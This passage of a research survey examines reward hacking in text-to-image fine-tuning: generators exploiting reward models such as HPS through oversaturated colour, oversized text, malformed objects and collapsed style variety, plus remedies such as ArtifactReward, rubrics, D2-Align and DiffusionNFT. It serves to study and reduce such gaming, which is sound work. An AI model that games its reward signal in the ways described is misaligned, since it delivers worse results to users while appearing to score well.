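With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS was indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score did worse than chance, and training on it could make malformed objects more common.

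The detector and the prompt-match model are about as accurate as HPS but fail differently. They gave most pairs equal scores, and when their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. Equal scores give reinforcement learning no signal to favor either image, so these rewards mostly ignore artifacts, whereas HPS pushes the model in a nearly random direction. For one pair showing rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, the detector gave both images 0.4 and the prompt-match model gave both 1.0. HPS scored the malformed image slightly higher, at 0.336 against 0.329.

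### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is the team's remedy. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its weights. The program shows it an image, asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and computes the reward from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

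Only the wording of the question is learned. The search starts with a plain question, which is tested on about 200 labelled images. A language model then reviews some of the mistakes, identifies what the wording missed and writes new versions. The program scores each version by the probability the model assigns to the correct labels when given that wording, keeps the best few and repeats. One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

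Hong and colleagues don't report a separate test set for those 200 or so images, so the 80% accuracy may be optimistic. However, *ArtifactLens* (2026) independently found that existing vision-language models can detect artifacts with only hundreds of labels. It warns that automatically written prompts tend to make the detector too cautious, and it deliberately tries prompts with a range of confidence thresholds.

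The team then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added and tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images. The table also covers a larger Janus-Pro with 7 billion weights.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
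| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Prompt match | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt match + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

ArtifactReward raised realism every time. When it was combined with HPS, aesthetic scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07, probably because the colours became less vivid, but stayed above the base model's level. ArtifactReward and WISE use different vision-language models to judge whether an image looks realistic, so a generator could raise both scores by exploiting an error that the two models share. Hong and colleagues did not check the gains with human votes.

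### Better than the base model, and still hacked

Tuning can exploit a reward in some respects and still make the model better overall, as it did with the small model trained on HPS alone. The model's realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45, and it improved on aesthetics and on WISE's measure of prompt consistency. If WISE stands in for the true reward, this model did not hack its reward by Laidlaw's definition. Yet its colours were oversaturated and its object-detection score fell during training.

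By contrast, HPS training lowered the larger model's realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and its consistency from 0.43 to 0.42, while aesthetics rose. By the same standard, this does count as hacking for anyone who cares more about realism than beauty. One plausible reason is that the small base model's images are so poor that almost any push towards attractive pictures improves them, while the larger model starts out better, so the same push can make its images less realistic. If so, results on a weak base model will make a reward look safer than it is.

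Human votes give clearer evidence of a model getting worse as its score rises. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.1-dev to render text, using text-recognition software as the reward. For 20 prompts, 21 people picked the best of four images, each from a different model.

| Model | Text score | Picked for quality | Picked for matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
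| Flow-GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later checkpoint | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |

Flow-GRPO had learned to make the lettering huge and straight, which raises the software's score but leaves little room for the rest of the picture. When asked about text accuracy, people rated the tuned models as tied 83% of the time, so they saw almost no benefit from the later checkpoint's higher score. The software also made the opposite mistake, giving 0.50 to an image whose words were correct but slanted.

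GDRO trains on groups of images generated in advance, with a loss that extends DPO from pairs to rankings. An added term keeps the best image in each group from becoming less likely. GDRO reached the same text score as the earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint in half the GPU time, with little drop in quality.

The same study offers a cheap warning sign. Let $\hat u$ be the average of three quality scores from UnifiedReward, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The corrected score is

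$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2$$

For Flow-GRPO, the formula's value rose from 0.45 to 0.55 at the earlier checkpoint and then fell to 0.48 at the later one, although the text score was still rising. The formula is crude, and its constants suit this task, but the drop would have given a developer a reason to stop training.

### Steep rewards and adversarial examples

Researchers proposed several causes of reward hacking in 2026. To test their comparison with adversarial attacks, Kim and Sim measured how steep the reward is around the generated images:

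$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

This is the average drop in score after a small step in the worst direction. If an image scores 0.35 and falls to 0.34 after the step, its score is fairly robust. If it falls to 0.25, most of its lead over a typical image may depend on details that nobody would notice.

Kim and Sim tracked this steepness while they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with one-step DRaFT. It had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images on steeper parts of the training reward tended to score worse on both. This fits the theory, but all the measurements were taken over the course of training, and any two quantities that change steadily during a run will correlate. The figures therefore cannot show that steepness caused the decline.

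Their remedy, flattening or smoothing the reward, is a better test because it deliberately changes the steepness. With it, PickScore rose instead of falling when AlignProp trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the benefit was smaller on stronger models. On the HPS benchmark's prompts, ordinary ReFL training raised SDXL's PickScore from 22.56 to 22.66, and smoothing raised it to 23.08. Stable Diffusion 3 started at 22.40 and scored 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 with smoothing, so smoothing only brought it back to about where it started. In the small human study, the smoothed models won 57% to 68% of comparisons on how well the image matched the text.

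The adversarial account suits methods that follow the reward's gradient, since the gradient points to tiny changes that raise the score but that people cannot see. It explains much less about Janus-Pro, whose training used only the scores. People can also easily see oversaturated colour, and HPSv2's bias towards vivid colour is broad enough for a model to discover by trial and error. Smoothing the reward over small distances wouldn't remove that bias.

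### One score for many qualities

A reward model like HPS combines beauty, correct objects, layout and sharpness into a single number, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AutoRubric-T2I* from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 500 training steps on HPSv3. The prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The tuned model added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high score.

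AutoRubric-T2I replaces the single number with a list of written rules, called a rubric, that it learns from only 256 preference pairs. A language model looks at each pair, explains why people preferred the winner and turns the explanation into general rules. A vision-language model then estimates the probability $p_j$ that an image satisfies rule $j$, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r = \sum_{j} w_j\,p_j$$

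A logistic regression fits the rule weights to predict the human choices, with a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights. It then writes new rules to cover pairs that the rubric ranks wrongly, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

The reward is still a single number, so a high score on one rule can still make up for a low score on another. But here each rule's probability can't exceed 1, so once an image satisfies the lighting rule, making the light more dramatic doesn't increase the reward.

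Kao and colleagues used the rubric to train a rank-32 adapter with Flow-GRPO. The table shows results on the short prompts of two benchmarks that test whether images follow instructions. The control is AutoRule, an earlier method that gives all its rules equal weight.

| Reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | UniGenBench++ | TIIF |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 68.8 |
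| AutoRule | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 62.7 | 71.6 |

Training with HPSv3 lowered the model's score on one benchmark and raised it on the other, so a researcher using only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the training made the model worse at following prompts. On UniGenBench++, most of the advantage over HPSv3 comes from using explicit rules, and the learned weights add only 0.6 points.

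Thirty people each chose among images from these four models for 20 prompts. They picked AutoRubric-T2I's image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues give a confidence interval of 41% to 49%, calculated as if the 600 choices were independent. With only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is larger, though the lead over chance is probably real.

Explicit rules are easy to inspect, and some of the learned ones look easy to exploit. In the rubric learned from HPSv3's data, the most heavily weighted rule favors realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another puts composition and atmosphere ahead of correct text and object counts when the picture is much more beautiful. These rules describe what the voters rewarded, so the rubric has inherited their biases. A developer can delete such a rule, which is impossible with a bias encoded in HPSv3's weights. However,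 using the rubric requires running the vision-language model 20 times for every image.

### Targets for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame reward hacking on the use of one target for all prompts. An image of a plain grey wall may never reach the aesthetic score of a sunset. Common losses have the form $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, where $C$ is the same for every prompt, and Ba and colleagues argue that training toward this shared target drives the model to shortcuts on prompts where high rewards are out of reach. But $C$ has no effect on the gradient, so the problem must be that the loss keeps pushing rewards up even after an image is as good as its prompt allows.

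Their method estimates a target for each prompt before training. It generates 50 images, scores them with several reward models and keeps the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image matches or beats on every score. If three images score (0.8, 0.3), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), the second beats the third on both scores, so the frontier consists of the first two. Training then moves weaker images towards the frontier by optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance.

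Ba and colleagues also blame weak reward models. In their test, CLIP predicted 60% of human choices and HPS 73%, while two newer models, ICT and HP, predicted about 88%. ICT and part of the test data come from the same group's earlier work. During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

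One test for hacking is how often a tuned model's image beats the base model's on all four scores at once. An adapter trained on HPS for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo won 88% of comparisons on HPS, but only 8% of its images improved on all four scores. Four unrelated scores with this adapter's win rates would all improve about 7% of the time, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of hacking. The adapter's win rates of 37% on CLIP and 42% on HP are clearer evidence. The Pareto method improved all four scores for 17% of images, compared with 14% for the best alternative.

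Ten people also compared images from the Pareto method and other models. They preferred the Pareto images to the base model's 76% of the time, to the HPS adapter's 74% of the time, and to those of an adapter trained only on HP 61% of the time. The last figure suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from choosing a better reward model. The study used 300 prompts, but every win rate is a whole multiple of 1/93, so each may be based on only 93 comparisons. The margin of error would then be about 10 points, and the 61% win rate over the HP adapter would be barely distinguishable from an even split.

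### Selective penalties and specialised rewards

A KL penalty slows learning even where the reward is reliable. *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty only to the images whose reward is most uncertain, because reward hacking is most likely there. It also updates the reference model during training. DiffusionNFT with GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 400 steps without lowering its scores on metrics it was not trained on.

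*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward model against the generator, so the reward can adapt as the generator learns to exploit it. When the reward model started from PickScore, the generator won 70% of image-quality comparisons, though some of PickScore's bias remained.

By late 2026, developers were combining several specialised rewards. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four separate reward models, for prompt match, aesthetics, text rendering and visual naturalness. It includes a detector for deformed objects that needed only a modest amount of labelled data. Ban and colleagues add checks for known hacks, such as unrequested garbled text. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) draws a box around each structural defect, so that training can penalise a malformed hand without penalising a well-drawn face beside it.

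## Style narrowing in tuned FLUX models

Nearly all the reward models described so far, like a detector for malformed hands, score one picture at a time. A tuned model can therefore score well on all of them and still give all its pictures the same face, lighting and polish. Much of the evidence on this loss of variety comes from FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPS v2.1.

### Why an average score favours one look

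Suppose a prompt leaves the style open, and the base model produces a glossy photograph 30% of the time, a painting 40% and a pencil sketch 30%. A reward model gives the three styles average scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these small differences mean that raters would prefer the photograph to the painting 55% of the time and to the sketch 60% of the time.

As in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, the ideal tuned model multiplies each style's share by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the shares to sum to 1. The table shows how the shares change as the KL penalty weakens.

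| KL weight $\beta$ | Photograph | Painting | Sketch | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 30% | 8% | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

At $\beta = 1$, tuning multiplies the odds of a photograph over a sketch by 1.5, which equals the odds that raters prefer the photograph. At $\beta = 0.05$, the model draws a sketch about once in 3,000 images, although two in five raters would prefer the sketch.

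When the reward scores images one at a time, the model's average score is a weighted average of the styles' scores, so no mixture can beat the best single style. Unless styles tie exactly for best, mixing them lowers the average, and only the penalty, weighted by $\beta$, preserves variety. Training usually stops well before the model reaches the ideal distribution, so variety also depends on the number of training steps.

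### Variety across seeds and across prompts

The table describes variety across seeds, which is how much the images differ when the same prompt is run many times. A model can also lose variety across prompts, so that it produces a glossy photograph even when the user asks for a pencil sketch. Users can get around a narrow default by asking for a different style, but this doesn't help if the model doesn't follow the request.

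Variety among images for the same prompt and variety across prompts can change in opposite directions. For example, a higher guidance scale makes images for the same prompt more alike, but it also makes the model follow each prompt more closely, so images for different prompts may differ more.

To measure variety across seeds, researchers usually generate several images for a prompt, convert each into a vector with a vision network and average the distances between all pairs. LPIPS, a common distance measure, compares features inside a network to approximate how different two images look to people. Broken or irrelevant images also increase these distances, so a diversity score is hard to interpret without a check on quality.

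### DivGenBench

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of variety as a form of reward hacking and call it preference mode collapse. They built a benchmark for it, DivGenBench, with 800 prompts for each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the prompts vary | What the score measures |
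|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and 40 facial features | Average similarity between faces, according to a face-recognition network (lower is better) |
| Style | 27 historical art styles | How much of the range of real paintings the images cover |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | How differently the objects sit in several images for one prompt |
| Tone | 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness | The sum of the standard deviations of those three properties |

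To measure variety in style, a program matches each generated image to the real painting closest to it in style and counts the different paintings matched. It estimates what this count would be with unlimited images, then divides by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. If a model's images all share one style, they match the same few paintings and the score is near 0.

For layout, an object detector draws boxes around the objects in two images, and a program pairs the boxes across the images to maximize their total overlap. If the paired boxes overlap by 60% on average, the pair of images contributes 0.4 to the score. The layout score is the only one of the four that measures variety across seeds.

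The scores measure how much the images vary but don't check whether each one matches its prompt. A model that made pictures dark or bright at random would score well on tone. Drawing the wrong number of boats would raise the layout score, because an unmatched box counts as zero overlap.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with several methods, including Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO. The last row shows their own method, D2-Align.

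| Model | HPS v2.1 | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

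Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, including three quarters of its style coverage. It used settings configured for a different reward, PickScore, so a KL weight chosen for HPS might have preserved more variety.

When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score for prompt match to the reward, Flow-GRPO's style coverage recovered to 0.133 and its tone score to 0.316. Face similarity fell to 0.276, about the same as in the base model. Rewarding prompt match therefore limits the loss of variety across prompts, although style, layout and tone scores stayed below the base model's.

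Human judgments agree with the scores. In a study described in the supplement to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse*, twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of images across four dimensions and chose which of five models best showed the requested variety without repetition. A model would be chosen 20% of the time by chance. On tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and DanceGRPO 10.3%, compared with 26.7% for untuned FLUX and 33.7% for D2-Align. On style, Flow-GRPO got 8.6%, untuned FLUX 18.2% and D2-Align 37.3%. With only 20 sets per dimension, D2-Align's lead over untuned FLUX on tone could be due to chance, but the drop for the two GRPO models is much larger.

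### D2-Align: changing the reward's direction

HPS v2.1, like the original HPS, compares an image's vector with the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image, which brought the score closer to human judgment. Instead of choosing such words by hand, D2-Align learns a vector $b$ that shifts every prompt's vector $e$. It builds the corrected prompt vector with a formula like that for guidance:

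$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \text{normalize}(e \pm b)$$

With $\omega = 1.5$, and ignoring the rescaling to length 1, this is $(e - b) + 1.5 \times 2b = e + 2b$, so every prompt moves in the same direction by the same amount.

Training has two stages. The first freezes the generator and adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximize the corrected scores of the generator's images. The second freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

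Chen and colleagues argue that the shift removes the reward model's bias towards certain looks. Another possible reason for the effect, based on the formula, is that the shift acts much like a KL penalty. The first stage should move $b$ towards the average vector of the untuned model's images, so the second stage partly rewards images that resemble those.

In a separate study with 100 ordinary prompts, 20 people choosing the best of five images picked D2-Align's 48.2% of the time. Its lead was largest for detail, where they picked it 61.7% of the time, and much smaller for colour, at 29.0%.

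D2-Align gained less reward than the GRPO methods, and that alone would preserve some variety. However, Flow-GRPO with the added CLIP reward had the same HPS score as D2-Align (0.343), and D2-Align still covered almost twice as much of the style range (0.253 against 0.133) and had more varied layouts (0.636 against 0.506). D2-Align's correction may not explain the whole difference, because the two models also had different rewards and training lengths.

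Chen and colleagues also added the learned vector to DanceGRPO's reward and left its other settings unchanged. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, both above untuned FLUX. But the HPS score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, leaving less than a fifth of the original gain over the base model. The right control would be an ordinary DanceGRPO run stopped at an HPS score of 0.319, because it might also have kept most of its variety.

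### Paying for variety directly

Other remedies change different parts of training. *GARDO*, which applies the KL penalty only to images with a suspicious reward, also changes how much the model learns from each good image. It multiplies each positive Flow-GRPO advantage $A_i$ by the image's distance $d_i$ to the most similar one in its group:

$$A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

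If two images both have an advantage of 1, but one is a near copy of another image ($d = 0.02$) and the other is unusual ($d = 0.3$), the unusual one has 15 times as much influence. Since these distances are usually below 1, the formula mostly reduces the influence of near copies. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the model isn't rewarded for an image just because it is unusual.

The main test of GARDO used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a GenEval reward and measured variety across seeds. The diversity score was 21.84 for the base model and 15.6 after GRPO training without a KL penalty. GARDO scored 19.98 without its diversity rule and 24.95 with it, at the same GenEval score of 0.95. An ordinary KL penalty kept diversity at 21.73, but GenEval reached only 0.81 in the same number of steps. GARDO worked less well with DiffusionNFT, where its diversity score was 14.57, a third below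 the base model's.

*PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) addresses instability in training. In GRPO for flow-matching models, the formula for the sampler's random steps gives some steps far more weight in the update than others, regardless of their importance. PCPO makes each step's weight proportional to the share of the path from noise to image that it covers. On FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2.1 as the reward, PCPO took 148 epochs to reach the score that DanceGRPO reached in 209. The Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 46.23 to 40.38, and evaluators preferred PCPO's images to DanceGRPO's.

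Lee and Ye present PCPO as a defence against collapse, but it did not improve variety across seeds on FLUX. The LPIPS distance was 0.5736 for DanceGRPO and 0.5708 for PCPO, a difference well within chance. Variety did improve on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the larger of two batch sizes, where the distance rose from 0.6321 to 0.6525. On FLUX, PCPO therefore mainly improves picture quality and speeds up training.

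A more fundamental change is to reward a whole set of images, since a set can score higher for being varied. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the Fréchet Inception Distance as the reward. Calculating it from scratch for every update would take tens of thousands of new images, so they keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, swap 50 of them for new ones of the same classes and recalculate the distance. All 50 new images share the result as their reward. If the pool already has plenty of one kind of image, adding more will not bring it closer to the real images.

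The test used SiT, a generator that takes an ImageNet category instead of a written prompt. The distance fell from 8.30 to 5.77. Training on ImageReward, which scores each image separately, raised it to 34.26 and produced near-identical pictures with rainbow patterns. A distance based on a different vision network also fell, so the gain does not depend on one measure. However, the improvement barely carried over to the deterministic sampler that people normally use.

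The method also needs a collection of real images as its target. ImageNet photographs show what the world looks like rather than what people prefer, so for preference tuning someone would have to assemble a collection that is both attractive and varied. The tuned model would reflect that person's choices.

### Where the glossy look comes from

Raters' preferences partly explain the narrowing. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, told 47 participants that they would be ranking AI-generated faces, although half of the faces were real photographs. Between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image, even when told to judge only fidelity and quality. They rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so the rankings may have somewhat influenced those ratings.

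The bias was also stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. This matters because Pick-a-Pic told its users to click the image they personally preferred, while the instructions for ImageReward's data emphasised prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. People who took longer over the survey showed less bias, though that trend could be due to chance.

Reward models learn the bias from such votes. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how each edit changed the score. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30. PickScore and HPS v2.1 both started from CLIP, but CLIP itself showed no such pattern, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

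Optimising images for these scores can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and searched for starting noise that raised the HPS v2.1 score. With the generator PixArt-α, the faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar search in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), using HPS and ImageReward as rewards, turned people of various ethnicities into White people.

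The problem extends beyond faces. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 image captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, clashing colours or gloom. For each caption, they compared an image made from the original with one made from the rewrite to see which one a reward model scored higher for the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 scored the better match higher only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPS v2.1, 85% for PickScore and 91% for CLIP, so the severity of the problem depends on the reward model.

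HPSv3's training data may explain its poor result. According to Guo and colleagues, its annotators first had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This filtering removes careless votes but also most pairs on which tastes differ.

The same bias appears in tuned versions of FLUX. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted one of four emotions into each. They then used BLIP, an image-text model without preference training, to score how clearly the face showed the requested emotion.

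| Model | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO on HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Tuned with Pref-GRPO | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Tuning with DanceGRPO improved happy faces but weakened every negative emotion, even though the reward included how well the image matched the prompt. Pref-GRPO, which uses a pairwise judge, did not weaken negative emotions.

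Black Forest Labs developed FLUX.1 Krea with the company Krea to avoid the glossy look, and BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement presents it as a model that overcomes the oversaturated "AI look". According to Krea, as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), part of the problem arises before preference tuning, because developers select training images with aesthetic predictors whose biases pass to the generator. Krea also considers tuning on "global" user preference suboptimal for matters of taste, though it sees large and varied data as helpful for anatomy or text. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), another summary of Krea's findings, lists simple symmetric compositions, soft textures and less varied colour as results of mixing tastes.

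Averaging ratings can produce a look that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half the raters score gritty pictures 1 and glossy ones 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone scores a bland compromise 0.6. Gritty and glossy pictures each average 0.5, so a model trained on the average score will produce the compromise.

Krea's explanation is plausible, but FLUX.1 Krea does not prove it. The model started from a rawer checkpoint than FLUX.1-dev, so its wider range of styles may come from that checkpoint as much as from Krea's choice of images.

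Some recent systems avoid this look. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) examined faces generated by 27 systems from prompts that did not mention appearance. According to automatic measures, faces from 13 of the systems were more than one standard deviation more attractive than photographs. Most of these systems were earlier or open-weight models. Faces from three recent commercial systems, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Grok Image, scored the same as photographs or lower.

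### Did raters ask for less variety?

One defence of narrowing is that it gives people what they voted for. A base model learns from loosely curated images, and some of its variety is bad framing, muddy colour and extra fingers. If the third style in the toy example were malformed pictures instead of sketches, tuning would be meant to remove it. Most users also type short prompts and want an attractive picture without further effort, so it makes sense for the default to suit the majority.

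This defence has some force for variety across seeds, but the votes support it less than they seem to. Preferring one picture to another doesn't show that a rater wants the next ten to look like it. A person could choose the glossy photograph every time and still be annoyed to get four almost identical ones. Measuring whether raters want variety would require them to compare whole sets of images.

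The defence of style narrowing fails when prompts request different styles, because users have said what they want. In the 80-set study, people who saw the requested tones and styles chose untuned FLUX more often than the Flow-GRPO version. Guo and colleagues add that ignoring such requests teaches users to accept the model's style over their own taste.

A model can make attractive images by default and still follow requests for unattractive ones. On the original captions in Guo's test, Google's Nano Banana had an average HPSv3 score of 12.1, about the same as FLUX.1-dev's 12.2. When the prompts asked for unattractive qualities, Nano Banana's average fell to 2.7, as expected of a model that follows the prompt. FLUX.1-dev's average fell only to 9.1, and the DanceGRPO version's average fell from 13.9 to 12.8.

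Developers can also leave the choice to users, as Krea did by releasing its later model, Krea 2, as two checkpoints. Turbo produces finished images in eight steps, while RAW is a more varied base model for people who want to train their own adapters.

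## The Arena experiment: adapters trained on five million votes, 2026

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues combined several of the remedies from earlier experiments in one recipe. They used it to train adapters for two strong base models, FLUX.2-dev (32 billion weights) and Ideogram 4 (9.3 billion weights). Ideogram 4 was then the highest-ranked open model on Arena. Visitors to the site compared the tuned models with others in blind votes.

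### The votes and the reward model

The preference reward comes from Arena's records. Ban and colleagues took the votes from April 2025 to June 2026 and removed careless voters and poor prompts. That left about 5 million pairs of images from more than 100 models, roughly six times as many pairs as in Pick-a-Pic.

The reward model was Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that can also read images, trained to score an image for a given prompt using the Bradley–Terry loss and a single pass through the votes. The training code made slight random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of every image and added faint noise. This makes the reward model less likely to rely on tiny differences in these properties. But the saturation changed by at most 5%, so if voters broadly like vivid colour, the reward model will still learn that preference.

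The team took 10,000 prompts from Arena for tuning and another 1,000 for testing. A language model first removed requests to edit an existing image, very short prompts, prompts that depend on obscure names and prompts not in English. An early run on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 percentage points worse. The test prompts went through the same filter, so the results apply more to detailed English prompts than to everything people type.

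### The DiffusionNFT loss

Ban and colleagues trained with *DiffusionNFT*, which does without Flow-GRPO's random sampler and needs only the finished image and its reward. It adds noise to the image, as ordinary training does, which gives a true velocity $v$ for the network to predict. Let $v_\theta$ be the prediction of the model in training and $v_{\text{old}}$ that of the earlier copy that generated the image. The loss is

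$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2$$

$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

The weight $r$ runs from 0 for a bad image to 1 for a good one. With $\beta = 1$, the value that Ban and colleagues used, $v^+$ is the model's own prediction, so the loss for an image with $r = 1$ is the ordinary training loss on that image. The second prediction, $v^-$, is the reflection of $v^+$ through $v_{\text{old}}$, so training $v^-$ towards a bad image moves the model away from that image.

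For a single image, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the old model predicts 0.5 for one number in the grid and the true value is 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the best prediction is 0.6 when $r = 1$, 0.56 when $r = 0.8$, 0.5 when $r = 0.5$ and 0.4 when $r = 0$. An average image therefore does not change the model. A real update averages over many images, so the model changes only in directions that separate the better images from the worse ones. A smaller $\beta$ makes every change larger, which speeds up training but makes it less stable.

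In the original experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 updates. The starting score was low because the model ran without guidance. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 updates to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in wall-clock time. When the researchers removed the term with $v^-$, the rewards collapsed almost immediately.

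To get $r$, Ban and colleagues subtract the average reward of the 24 images for the same prompt, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch and call the result $A$. Then

$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{A}{5},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

so an image one standard deviation above its group's average gets a weight of 0.6. Dividing by the batch's spread, as Sun and colleagues also suggested, keeps near ties within a group small.

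The FLUX.2 adapter had rank 64 and $\alpha = 128$. Training ran on 32 GPUs for 150 updates, each using 1,152 new images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 173,000 images in total.

### A checklist of what the prompt requests

During development, Gemini 3.5 Flash judged images in place of voters. It compared the tuned model's image with the base model's for each of the 1,000 test prompts, once in each order, and a split verdict counted as half a win. Tuned with the Arena reward alone, FLUX.2 won 50.7% of the time, so the five million votes had produced almost no improvement. As training went on, the tuned model lost more and more comparisons on following the prompt, though it stayed about even on looks.

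*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had already reported this trade-off in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33%, but a measure of how many of the prompt's requirements the image met fell by about 14%. The paper's remedy, which the later experiment adopts, is to use that measure as a separate reward.

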